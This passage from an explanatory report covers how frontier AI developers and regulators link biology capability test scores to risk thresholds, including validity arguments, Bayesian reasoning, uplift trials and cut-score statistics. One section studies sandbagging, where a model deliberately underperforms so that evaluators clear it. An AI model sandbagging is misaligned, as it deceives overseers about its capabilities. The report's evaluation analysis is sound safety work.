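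GPT-5.5 is at least a partial example from 2026. OpenAI proposed a cut score for the protein-binding test, which is the kind of information the criterion on scores requires. But OpenAI treated the model as High even though it scored close to zero, so we can infer only that a very low score on this test was not enough to rule out the High level. We can't determine from the cut score alone what would have been enough.

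### What the EU Code requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is broader than STREAM because it covers running tests and making decisions as well as reporting. The rules that matter here are in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the European Commission describes as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it.

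Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, describe how they will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify why this use ensures that the risk is acceptable. They cannot replace the tiers with another criterion when the risk is a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack or accident, a large-scale cyberattack, loss of control over a model, or harmful manipulation. If a signatory finds a risk unacceptable, it may not go ahead with the model until it has taken measures and assessed the risk again.

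Requiring signatories to justify their use of measurable tiers comes close to requiring a link between scores and thresholds, since a signatory would seem to need some account of how test results place a model in a tier. But the chapter does not define "measurable" or require signatories to name a score. A signatory might describe a tier in words, list the relevant tests and leave the rest to expert judgement. Whether that is enough depends on how strictly the AI Office, the EU body that receives the reports, interprets "measurable".

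The Code requires signatories to set capability thresholds and argue that these keep risk acceptable. Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but a purely qualitative rating such as "moderate" is allowed. Summaries can make the requirement sound stronger than it is. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares company frameworks with the Code, paraphrases it as a duty to set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk", which would be risk thresholds rather than capability thresholds.

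The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues for tiers based on expected harm because defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. Under the Code, each company makes that decision for itself. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that having to define tiers in advance keeps companies from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. A signatory can still change its tiers to suit a release by updating its framework, but it must explain how and why in a changelog and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it.

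Signatories must also build in a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, capabilities that improve after the assessment, users who get around safeguards, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. A company whose earlier models were more capable than its tests suggested should therefore use a wider margin for the next one. The Code gives no figure for the margin, so a signatory could meet this requirement with a cut score well below the level that worries it, or with a general statement that it has been cautious.

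Evaluations must be reproducible. Their results must be accurate within the test setting (internal validity) and a usable proxy for the model's behaviour elsewhere (external validity). Evaluators must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could. The Code treats 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. Outside evaluators must also test the model unless an exception applies.

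Under one of these exceptions, a signatory can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher, give or take a negligible error, on benchmarks of general capability and of the capability relevant to the risk. There must also be no new way for the harm to occur and no other known difference that would materially raise the risk. The earlier model must have been through the full assessment or have reached the market before the Code's publication, which limits the gradual rise in risk that can result when companies compare each release only with the one before. This rule clearly links test scores to a decision, but it compares two models and never refers to a threshold.

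The Code's reporting requirements are stricter than STREAM's in some respects. A signatory must provide at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, where STREAM requires a single example. The signatory must also give a detailed justification for accepting the risk, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold". These resemble falsification conditions, but they concern future events. For example, a developer might write that its justification fails if someone connects the model to automated laboratory equipment. STREAM's criterion concerns which results from the tests already run would have led to a different conclusion. A company could state either without the other, and the Code clearly requires only the future conditions. If one of those conditions comes about, the company must update its report.

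All of this goes to the AI Office. The public gets only a summary, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Outside researchers may therefore be unable to repeat Reed and colleagues' exercise on the fuller reports that the Code produces. This may not matter much for safety if the AI Office has enough qualified staff, but when the drafting chairs presented the final text, they warned that the office needed many more and recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people.

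### What California and New York require

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework with their thresholds and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments and the results. It does not regulate how developers run tests. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow the California law closely, imposes similar duties and takes effect in January 2027.

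Neither law requires a developer to explain what a score implies about a threshold. A company could publish its thresholds in one document and its test results in another, and leave readers to connect them. However, because Senate Bill 53 penalises companies for violating their own frameworks, a company that wrote a cut score or a falsification condition into its framework would make it enforceable. This should strengthen the commitment once made, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against making it. STREAM has the opposite effect, since it rewards precision but carries no penalty for breaking a stated rule. A company could reduce the conflict by putting its score ranges in the model report instead of the framework, although the ranges would then be less binding.

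### What technical guidance leaves open

Technical bodies have concentrated on helping evaluators obtain reliable scores. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US government's standards and measurement agency, sought comments until March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft guide intended for voluntary use. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST has also published an outline for a broader standard, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, and invited comments on it.

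Another NIST publication, AI 800-3, deals more directly with how to interpret results. NIST warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks rely on unstated assumptions, mix up different notions of performance and fail to quantify uncertainty properly, which can make it difficult or impossible to base a decision on the results. To address this, NIST proposes a statistical model that makes the assumptions explicit.

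Suppose that the test behind the 70% score had 50 questions, and that we treat them as a random sample of all the troubleshooting questions evaluators might have asked. The standard error is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 50, or about 6.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 57% to 83%. That range includes both of OpenAI's expert scores, 63% for the PhD scientist at the 80th percentile and 80% for the experts' pooled answers, so we could not say with confidence that the model did better than the first or worse than the second. With 200 questions, the interval would shrink to between 64% and 76%, and we could say both. Statistical guidance can support these comparisons, but it can't establish whether beating a PhD scientist on these questions means that a novice could build a weapon with the model's help.

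International standards have a similar gap. The AI Standards Hub lists a technical specification from the standards bodies ISO and IEC on evaluating the quality of AI systems. The specification gives no exact metrics or thresholds, on the grounds that these vary from system to system.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026, is the clearest statement of the gap. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU. The guide gives best practice for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests, but it expressly excludes the interpretation of results. It also excludes uplift studies, tests of safeguards and assessments that need specialist expertise, which often provide the most direct evidence on thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

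The guide still limits what evaluators can reasonably claim. They should define in advance what they are measuring, explain why their tasks suit that definition, and consider construct validity. They should also document whether a benchmark measures the capability directly, predicts an outcome of interest, or is related to their purpose only conceptually. OpenAI's troubleshooting test, for example, measures some specialist knowledge directly, but is related only conceptually to a novice's success in a laboratory. Documenting that before running the test makes it harder to present a high score as proof of uplift.

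The network also warns that automatic grading can push evaluators towards testing whatever a machine can easily score. This is a serious concern for biology thresholds, because it is much easier to grade a multiple-choice answer than to find out whether someone can keep a cell culture alive.

There are good reasons for general guidance not to cover how to interpret results. The risk a score indicates depends partly on how widely the developer releases the model. Outside evaluators also often lack the information, and nearly always lack the authority, to make that judgment. The Canadian and French members of the network have tried to help those who do make it. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends disclosing as much as possible by default, so that others can judge the quality and limits of an evaluation. It makes exceptions for material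 such as dangerous datasets, according to a summary by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. The same summary describes French advice that evaluators with limited resources should first determine which evidence is relevant to a decision.

But some of the disagreement goes beyond the division of labour. UK AISI reports that discussions between the network and the AI industry left open whether evaluations should use "risk models", theories of how the measured characteristic could lead to real-world effects. STREAM already requires a threat model for each test, and the EU Code requires signatories to model how each systemic risk could come about, even though the EU belongs to the network. These positions may be compatible, because a developer can do the modelling and have an outside evaluator supply only the scores. However, the evaluator would then have less basis for choosing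 tests relevant to the threat, and the developer could interpret the results without an independent check.

AEF-1 addresses independence more directly. This standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test models, and covers outside evaluators' working conditions, such as their access to the model and their freedom from the developer's control. Good conditions make a score more credible, but they don't determine what it means.

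### Which documents require a stated link

The last column of the table marks a link as required only if a developer or evaluator must explain what a score implies about the capability or risk level in question.

| Document | Legal force | Evidence named | Stated link from score to threshold required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | None | Chemical and biological benchmarks, with baselines, elicitation and an example question | Yes, for full credit on tests that matter to the conclusion |
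| EU Code, published by the European Commission | Voluntary, but signatories use it to show compliance with the AI Act | Benchmarks, uplift studies, red-teaming, risk modelling, monitoring after release and outside evaluation | Partly: signatories must justify measurable tiers and their acceptance of risk, but need not name a score |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Binding on large frontier developers | The developer's own risk assessments and their results | No |
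| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Similar to California | No |
| AI 800-2 draft, from NIST | Voluntary | Automated benchmarks | No fixed rule: covers analysis and reporting in general |
| AI 800-3, from NIST | Voluntary | Benchmark scores with explicit assumptions and uncertainty | No |
| ISO/IEC specification listed by the AI Standards Hub | Voluntary | Tests of an AI system's quality characteristics | No, and it gives no exact metrics or thresholds |
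| July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Voluntary | Existing automated tests, with a defined purpose and a justification for each | No, interpretation is out of scope |
| AEF-1 | Voluntary | Outside evaluations carried out with adequate access and independence | No |

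## How to choose tests that bear on the threshold

A developer can follow every reporting rule and still run the wrong test. STREAM gives credit for justifying why a test suits the capability of concern, but that justification will be weak if evaluators picked the test because it was available and then looked for a threat to match it. It is better to start from the threat model and then choose a test.

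### From the threat model to a proxy task

Evaluators can first break the threat model into steps and find the ones that stop the actor today. They can then choose a proxy task for each of those steps and write down why success on the proxy should correlate with success on the step.

Most steps toward severe harm need no test. If a novice can already complete a step with a search engine, a model that helps with it adds little. The steps worth testing are those that the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls bottlenecks, meaning barriers whose removal would bring severe harm closer. Developers usually find them by consulting specialists and studying past attempts. Which steps are bottlenecks depends on the actor, since a trained virologist already has bench skills that a novice lacks.

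Specialists can misjudge which steps novices will find hard. When Hong and colleagues planned their laboratory trial, they expected novices to struggle with cell culture, because people normally learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor. But 55% of the participants who had only the internet succeeded at it. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested. A developer that tested only a model's advice on cell culture would have been testing a step that stopped fewer than half of these novices.

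A proxy task should match the actor, the step and the working conditions as closely as safety allows. The table gives four examples from publicly reported biology tests.

| Possible bottleneck | Proxy task | Why success might carry over | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining specialist knowledge into a plan | Biologists write a full protocol for recovering a virus | People need a workable plan before they can follow one | A correct plan can fail in unskilled hands |
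| Diagnosing failed experiments | A model answers virology questions that include images | The questions concern practical laboratory problems | Experts wrote the questions, and a novice may not know what to ask |
| Getting past the screening of DNA orders | A model designs DNA fragments, which evaluators run through screening tools | Companies screen orders in order to stop dangerous ones | Companies may use other tools, or check the customer too |
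| Working at the bench | Novices grow cells and produce a harmless virus | Participants handle real cells and equipment | The organisers supply the laboratory and materials |

The last column matters as much as the one before it, because it identifies what evaluators should test next.

### The validity argument

Specialists in educational measurement call this kind of written reasoning a validity argument. They face a similar problem when an examiner must decide from a few hours of answers whether a candidate can safely practise medicine. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score rather than to the test itself. By this standard, a virology quiz can be valid evidence of what a model knows but poor evidence of what a novice could make with its help.

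Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, turned the idea into a procedure. The person using a test writes out each inference that leads from the performance to the decision, then looks for evidence on the doubtful ones. Kane's scheme has four inferences. For the model that answered 70% of the troubleshooting questions, they would be as follows.

- Scoring: the graders marked the answers correctly, so the model really did get 70% right.
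- Generalisation: the model would get about 70% on other questions of the same kind.
- Extrapolation: a model that can answer such questions would also help a novice at a bench.
- Decision: that much help is what the threshold means by "meaningful", so the developer should apply safeguards.

NIST's guidance mostly concerns scoring and generalisation, which evaluators can check by rerunning the model and adding questions. Adding questions cannot settle most disagreements about biology thresholds, because they are about how to extrapolate from test results to real-world risk.

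The argument can also go wrong before anyone writes a test question, if the concept to be measured hasn't been defined precisely. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) distinguish four levels: a broad background concept, a "systematized" version that defines it explicitly, the instrument that measures it, and the individual measurements. They argue that machine learning researchers tend to skip the second level. In biology, the background concept might be "uplift to novices". A systematized version might be "people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience complete these tasks more often, within eight weeks, than similar people with only the internet". The instrument would be a randomised trial, and one measurement would be whether a particular participant completed the tasks.

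Evaluators who skip the systematized concept can't easily tell whether a surprising result reflects the model or the test. Wallach and colleagues therefore also offer ways to question the validity of instruments and measurements. The later paper *Position* (2025) lists this "interrogation" among the processes that link the four levels. Evaluators should revisit their list of bottlenecks after a finding like the cell culture result in Hong's trial.

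Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that even the way evaluators add up a score involves a theory of the capability. An average treats every question as equally informative. OpenAI's troubleshooting test, for example, covers five stages of making a biological threat. Suppose each stage had ten questions, and a model answered every question correctly on three stages, half on the fourth and none on the fifth. It would score 35 out of 50, or 70%. If the fifth stage is what stops novices, this model is much less worrying than one that scores 70% on every stage.

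Jo and Wilson describe alternative models from educational testing that treat skills separately. In one, a person needs every skill to answer a question, and in another, any one skill is enough. Threat modeling involves the same choice. If the actor has to get through every bottleneck, evidence that the AI model fails at one of them is enough to rule the capability out. If the actor can get around that bottleneck, such as by hiring someone, the evidence is much weaker.

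### How often benchmarks come with an argument

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give the best available evidence on how often researchers justify their benchmarks. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and 29 expert reviewers coded the 445 benchmark papers that met the inclusion criteria. The reviewers recorded what each benchmark's creators claimed it measured, which tasks they used, how they scored them and what they concluded.

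Almost every paper had at least one weakness. Only 53.4% presented evidence for construct validity. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

One of their examples shows how a reasonable choice of questions can undermine a conclusion. Suppose researchers test a model on problems from a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not show that the model can handle large numbers, which language models struggle with. A biology test drawn from exam questions could have a similar flaw if the examiners left out experiments that fail for unclear reasons.

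These figures describe what researchers wrote down, and a benchmark can be sound even if nobody has defended it in print. When two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review covers conference papers, so it leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, which probably include many of those in model reports. Those tests may be better justified because the companies have more at stake, but Reed and colleagues' comparison of three model reports gives little reason to assume so.

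*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes the kinds of evidence a good justification would use. Content evidence shows that the tasks cover the whole capability, not just the part that is easy to score. Criterion evidence shows that scores predict an outcome outside the test. Convergent and discriminant evidence shows that scores correlate with related abilities and not with unrelated ones. Criterion evidence is the hardest to get for dangerous capabilities, because nobody can check a biology test against a record of attacks. Discriminant evidence is easier to get. For example, if scores on a biology test rise and fall with scores on a mathematics test, the biology test may mostly be measuring general ability.

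### Why an easy test can rule out but not rule in

Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model has the capability of concern. They give it an easy test of textbook knowledge. A model with the capability would have a 95% chance of passing, but one without it would also have a 60% chance.

Imagine 100 such models. Twenty are concerning, and 19 of those pass. Eighty are harmless, and 48 of those pass. So 67 models pass, of which 19 are concerning, or about 28%. Among the 33 that fail, only one is concerning, or about 3%. Bayes' rule gives the same results:

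P(concerning | pass) = (0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.67 ≈ 28%

P(concerning | fail) = (0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.80) = 0.01 / 0.33 ≈ 3%

A fail cuts the probability that the model is concerning to less than a sixth of what it was, because a concerning model would pass 95% of the time. A pass barely changes the evaluators' view, because a model that isn't concerning would also pass 60% of the time.

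Passing a hard test can be strong evidence that a model is concerning, while failing it is only weak evidence that the model is harmless. If a concerning model has a 40% chance of passing and a harmless one has a 2% chance, a pass raises the probability that the model is concerning from 20% to about 83%, but a fail lowers it only to about 13%. Evaluators who want to be able to support either conclusion will usually need both easy and hard tests.

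Running more easy tests is of limited help. With the same pass rates, the model would have to pass about six tests to raise the probability that it is concerning from 20% to 80%, and this assumes that the tests are independent once we know whether the model is concerning. Real benchmarks are not independent in this way, because a generally capable model tends to do well on all of them, so the sixth pass adds little evidence to the first.

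The pass rates are usually guesses. Psychometricians call a capable test-taker's chance of failing a question the "slip" probability, and an incapable one's chance of passing it the "guess" probability. In this example they are 5% and 60% for the test as a whole. Evaluators can at least look for signs that the guess probability is high. Caban cites a study of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. Saturation also raises the guess probability, because nearly every new model passes a saturated test. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks.

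A fail is also less reassuring when the starting probability is higher. If evaluators start with a 60% probability that the model is concerning, a fail on the same easy test lowers it to 16%, which is probably still too high to rule out concern. So as models improve, an easy test rules out concern for fewer of them, and each fail is less reassuring.

### When a low score means little

The value of a fail as evidence depends on whether evaluators elicited the model's best performance. Suppose poor prompting lowers the pass rates in the example from 95% to 70% for concerning models and from 60% to 45% for harmless ones. A model that fails then has a 12% chance of being concerning, four times the chance with good prompting. Poor prompting weakens the evidence from a pass much less, because the model has still shown that it can do the task.

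The Frontier Model Forum recommends that evaluators try to elicit the capabilities that the relevant adversary could realistically elicit. This usually means testing a version of the model that rarely refuses and giving it appropriate tools. The Forum also suggests leaving a margin for better elicitation techniques, or treating a result as valid only for a limited time, since users often discover better prompts soon after a release.

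These practices don't remove the problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports the highest score that any of several versions of the model, including one without safeguards, achieved on each automated biology test. Even so, Anthropic acknowledged that it had found oversights late in its evaluation process that put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities.

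Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, is worse than weak elicitation because weak elicitation affects harmless and concerning models alike, while only models with a dangerous capability can hide it. If sandbagging reduced a concerning model's chance of passing to 40% while harmless models still passed 60% of the time, a fail would raise the probability of concern from 20% to about 27%. Evaluators who believed the original numbers would think the fail had lowered that probability, and would clear the model. The Frontier Model Forum advises checking whether a low score reflects refusals or sandbagging, and testing more thoroughly when a model does unexpectedly badly. This is sensible, but it only catches models that underperform enough to look odd. A rule-out therefore needs separate evidence that the model was not sandbagging.

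### What each kind of assessment can show

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three kinds of assessment.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one that evaluators have already examined. Evaluators can judge the new model safe if it is less capable than a model the developer judged safe without safeguards, or if it is similar to a model that safeguards made safe and will have the same safeguards. The comparison is informative when both models are far from the threshold. Near the threshold, a small gain on a benchmark could reflect real progress towards a dangerous capability. The comparison may also miss new kinds of ability, such as operating a computer.

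A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model can remove a particular barrier. Developers often compare the result with the performance of human experts, assuming that a novice whose work with the model stays well below expert level is not yet dangerous. The assessment can mislead if developers choose the wrong bottleneck. It also usually tests one model at a time, whereas an attacker could use one model for ideas and another for the details.

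In a threat simulation, people or the model itself carry out a substantial part of the scenario in safe conditions. The simulation doesn't depend on having identified the right bottleneck, and it measures uplift directly if there is a control group. But the organisers have to provide a laboratory and define the goal, which removes obstacles that a real attacker would face.

Evaluators can use expert red-teaming and uplift trials within these assessments. For Claude Mythos Preview, more than a dozen specialists sought the model's help throughout the process, from first idea to release, and rated it on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, indicating that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts rated it 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Several experts found that the model helped most where the user knew least. One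 warned that this might partly be an illusion, because people are bad at spotting errors outside their own field. This is a good reason not to rely on experts' impressions alone when the threshold concerns novices.

| Method | What it can show | Cost | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative capability assessment | The new model is no more dangerous than an earlier one | Days, mostly automated | Misses new abilities, and small gains are hard to interpret near the threshold |
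| Bottleneck assessment | The model cannot yet remove a known barrier | A few days to a couple of weeks | Specialists chose the wrong barrier |
| Expert red-teaming | What help a specialist can get, and where the model goes wrong | More than a dozen experts at Anthropic | Ratings are subjective, and experts are not novices |
| Written uplift trial | People produce better plans with the model | Up to 16 hours per participant at Anthropic | Small groups, and nobody carries out the plan |
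| Laboratory threat simulation | People complete more of the real work with the model | 153 people for eight weeks in the trial by Hong and colleagues | Too few people succeed for the trial to detect an effect |

The Bayes example suggests running the cheap methods first. They can clear weak models within days, and a model they don't clear warrants a harder test. The Frontier Model Forum describes roughly this sequence but notes that developers often run several kinds of assessment at once. It also doubts that threat simulations are feasible for every model, and suggests running them periodically to assess the risk from current models in general.

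### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues' trial is the largest public study of novices doing this kind of laboratory work with AI. Participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions without instruction. They were given goals, such as keeping cells alive through three rounds of growth, but had to find the protocols and choose the materials themselves. The models ran without safety classifiers. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

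In the main comparison, only nine people completed the core sequence, 5.2% of those with models and 6.6% of those without. The estimated ratio between the groups was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut completion by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. Given how few people finished, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

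The intermediate results are more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group (P = 0.059), and did so about six days sooner. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for new causal claims, P below 0.005, which the cell culture results do not meet. Still, the consistent direction suggests that the models helped people get started and make progress. Someone with a year to work might turn that progress into a finished product.

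The trial also gives clues about why benchmarks overstated the models' usefulness. In the DNA assembly task, models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices would have had trouble noticing these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image, so some participants may not have used the models effectively. The researchers could not separate the effects of model errors from those of ineffective use, although participants who used the models more did not do better at cell culture.

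Participants got access to new models as companies released them, including GPT-5 in August 2025. This made the trial more realistic, because a real user would upgrade, but the guidelines recommend fixing the model version so that readers know what the trial tested. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, divided the work into separate tasks, and simplified some of it, so even a high success rate would not have shown that a novice could complete the whole project alone.

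### Sixteen hours of planning

Anthropic's virology protocol trial used a newer model and a narrower task. Biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in biological weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a challenging virus from synthetic DNA. Graders scored the protocols on a 96-point rubric that included 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

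| Group | Size | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier trial | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone as an agent | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Anthropic reports that the group using Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a control group of six people who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one written with Mythos Preview still had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable, and the group's average was well above that.

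The same model had passed three cheaper tests. It scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic's cut score was 0.80, and 0.574 on the virology questions with images, where experts averaged 0.221. A reader who saw only those results might have expected the biologists to do much better.

The model made about as many critical errors when it ran as an agent without the participants, which suggests that clumsy prompting was not the main problem. But there were only five agent runs, and better tools might have helped. The comparison between models is also weak. The group with Opus 4.6 did worse than the earlier group with Opus 4.5, perhaps because it had three days instead of four, or by chance. With groups this small, a difference of one or two errors is hard to interpret.

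The choice of participants affects what the result can support. If PhD biologists make four fatal errors with the model's help, undergraduates would probably make more, so the trial is reasonable evidence that novices could not have written a working protocol in that time. If the biologists had succeeded, the trial would have been weak evidence about novices, who might not have recognised a good protocol or been able to follow it. The format may also understate people's ability, because someone in a laboratory can notice a mistake and try again. Even with this result, Anthropic found it hard to be confident either way about whether the model had reached its threshold for known weapons, and it applied the safeguards.

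The common biology threshold describes a novice using a current model to make a weapon, and neither trial tested that. Hong and colleagues studied novices working at a lab bench, but with models from mid-2025. Anthropic studied a 2026 model, but with trained biologists working at a desk. Neither trial covered acquiring materials or releasing the weapon. The trials also measured different things, so it would be a mistake to average them into a general finding that models give modest help.

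Threat simulations and trials with novices may be most useful for improving cheaper tests. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using threat simulations to find which scores on bottleneck tests correspond to real-world success. The models in Hong's trial had strong benchmark results, yet few of the people who used them finished the tasks. If that result holds up in a larger trial, then models that give novices little practical help often pass those benchmarks, so evaluators should set the guess probability high.

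## How to set the score that counts

After choosing a test, evaluators have to decide which scores would count as evidence that a model has or hasn't reached the risk threshold. The hard part is explaining why the cutoff should be 60% rather than 50% or 80%, and how far below it a model must score before the difference is meaningful.

### Where a cut score can come from

Developers often base the cut score on human performance. One cut score in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 required the model to match or beat humans on all four biology tasks the company had taken from LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice test. Opus 4 did so on three tasks but fell well short on interpreting figures, so it did not reach the cut score. That result is less reassuring if a novice could get around the weakness by describing the figure in words.

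A human baseline is easy to understand and changes less over time than the scores of the latest models. But it is better suited to ruling a capability out than to ruling it in, because a model that matches an expert's score can't give a novice the expert's bench skills. McCaslin and colleagues also point out that the baseline can be too low if participants lack time, tools or incentives, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

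Anthropic had a different problem with SecureBio's "creative biology" questions, which nobody had yet tested on human experts. SecureBio expected experts to score about 10%, but an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already scored 41%. A cut score at expert level would therefore not have separated new models from old ones. Anthropic decided to treat a score close to Sonnet 3.7's as weak evidence against the capability. It would not use the test for a strong rule-out, because a series of small improvements can make it hard to see when a model passes a threshold.

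Examiners who set pass marks for professional licences often use the Angoff method. Experts imagine a borderline candidate, who only just deserves to pass, and estimate the probability that this person would answer each question correctly. The sum of the probabilities is the cut score. For a dangerous capability, the borderline candidate would be the weakest model that still meets the threshold. Suppose the experts think such a model would have a 90% chance of answering each of 20 easy questions correctly, 60% for each of 18 medium ones and 30% for each of 10 hard ones. The cut score is then 18 + 10.8 + 3 = 31.8 out of 48, or about 66%.

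This method makes experts look closely at what the test contains, and it works even if no existing model has the capability. However, experts have to imagine a borderline model without ever having seen one, whereas examiners have usually met many borderline students. Models also fail some questions that people find easy and pass some that people find hard, so experts may misjudge how hard a question is for a model. If the threshold is vague, each expert will imagine a different model.

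McCaslin and colleagues illustrate a quicker form of expert judgement with an invented panel of eight biosecurity specialists, who consider the overall score instead of each question. After three rounds of a Delphi process, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing the group's answers, the panel agrees that a score of 45–65% is moderately concerning and anything higher is highly concerning. However, outsiders can't trace the 65% threshold back to particular questions and challenge it.

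Evaluators can also set the cut score by comparing groups known to have or lack the capability. For example, experienced virologists might average 70% on a test and undergraduates 40%, with scores in both groups normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. A cut score of 55%, halfway between the averages, would misclassify about 7% of each group. This method uses actual performance, but the groups are hard to find because nobody has a collection of AI models known to help novices make weapons. Evaluators would have to use people and assume that a given score indicates the same capability in a model as in a person. They have somewhat better evidence about models that lack the capability, because few of the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues finished the laboratory work.

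The last approach works backwards from risk. The developer decides how much risk is acceptable, estimates how much help from a model would exceed it, and finds the score that corresponds to that much help. Only this approach of the four starts from the harm the threshold is meant to prevent, but every step requires an estimate, and an error in any estimate shifts the cut score.

Occasionally the score can be taken almost directly from the threshold. Anthropic had a checkpoint for models that could reliably complete a majority of software tasks that take an entry-level engineer two to eight hours. It translated "a majority" into a pass rate above 50% on 42 programming problems that people had estimated would take more than an hour. Some of these were presumably shorter than the tasks in the threshold, which makes the test somewhat easier than the threshold requires. That is appropriate when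 the aim is to show that a model falls below the threshold. Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 problems, or 40%.

### Why 56% may not be below 60%

In McCaslin and colleagues' invented model report, the rule-out score is 60%, which is the average score of novices with an undergraduate science degree on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The argument is that answering these questions is much easier than helping someone at a lab bench, so a model that scores below the novices will not manage the harder task. The invented developer admits as a weakness that about 30% of the questions cover a narrow set of techniques that most misuse would not involve.

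Suppose that the test has 48 independent questions and a model answers 27 correctly, or 56%. It might have done better on another 48 of the same kind, so evaluators can calculate an upper bound on its true score and rule the capability out only if that bound is below 60%. With a normal approximation, the one-sided 95% upper bound is

upper bound = p + 1.645 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For 27 correct answers, this gives 0.5625 + 1.645 × 0.0716, or about 68%, so the result does not rule the capability out. With 24 correct answers the bound is still 62%. With 23 (48%) it falls to 59.8%, just low enough.

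A nominal cut score of 60% has therefore become a working rule-out score of 48%. With this lower score, evaluators will fail to clear many weak models. A model with a true score of 50% would get 23 or fewer questions right only about 44% of the time. A longer test would help. On a 200-question test, a model could get up to 108 answers right (54%) and still be cleared. Running the same 48 questions ten times would help less, because repetition averages out the randomness in the model's answers but not in the choice of questions.

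The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If several concern the same experiment, a model that misunderstands the experiment will probably get all of them wrong, so together they provide less information than unrelated questions would. A common correction replaces n with an effective number of questions:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of questions in each group and r is the correlation between answers within a group. If the 48 questions come in twelve groups of four with a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 48 / 1.9, or about 25. The upper bound for 23 correct answers then rises to 64%.

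Evaluators can easily make this mistake when questions have several parts. Another example from McCaslin and colleagues has 48 questions, with an average of six laboratory steps to check per question. An evaluator who treated all 288 steps as independent would add only about 5 percentage points to a score near 50%, instead of the 12 points appropriate for 48 independent questions.

The 60% baseline is uncertain too, because it comes from a limited number of people. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented expert baseline, from 15 participants, with a 95% interval of 51.7% to 72.3%, which implies a standard error of about 5.3 points. If the novice baseline were equally uncertain, evaluators would combine the two standard errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The table shows the highest result that rules out the capability under each assumption.

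| Assumption | Most correct answers, out of 48, that rule out the capability |
|---|---|
| No allowance for chance | 28 (58%) |
| 48 independent questions, exact baseline | 23 (48%) |
| Twelve groups of four related questions, exact baseline | 21 (44%) |
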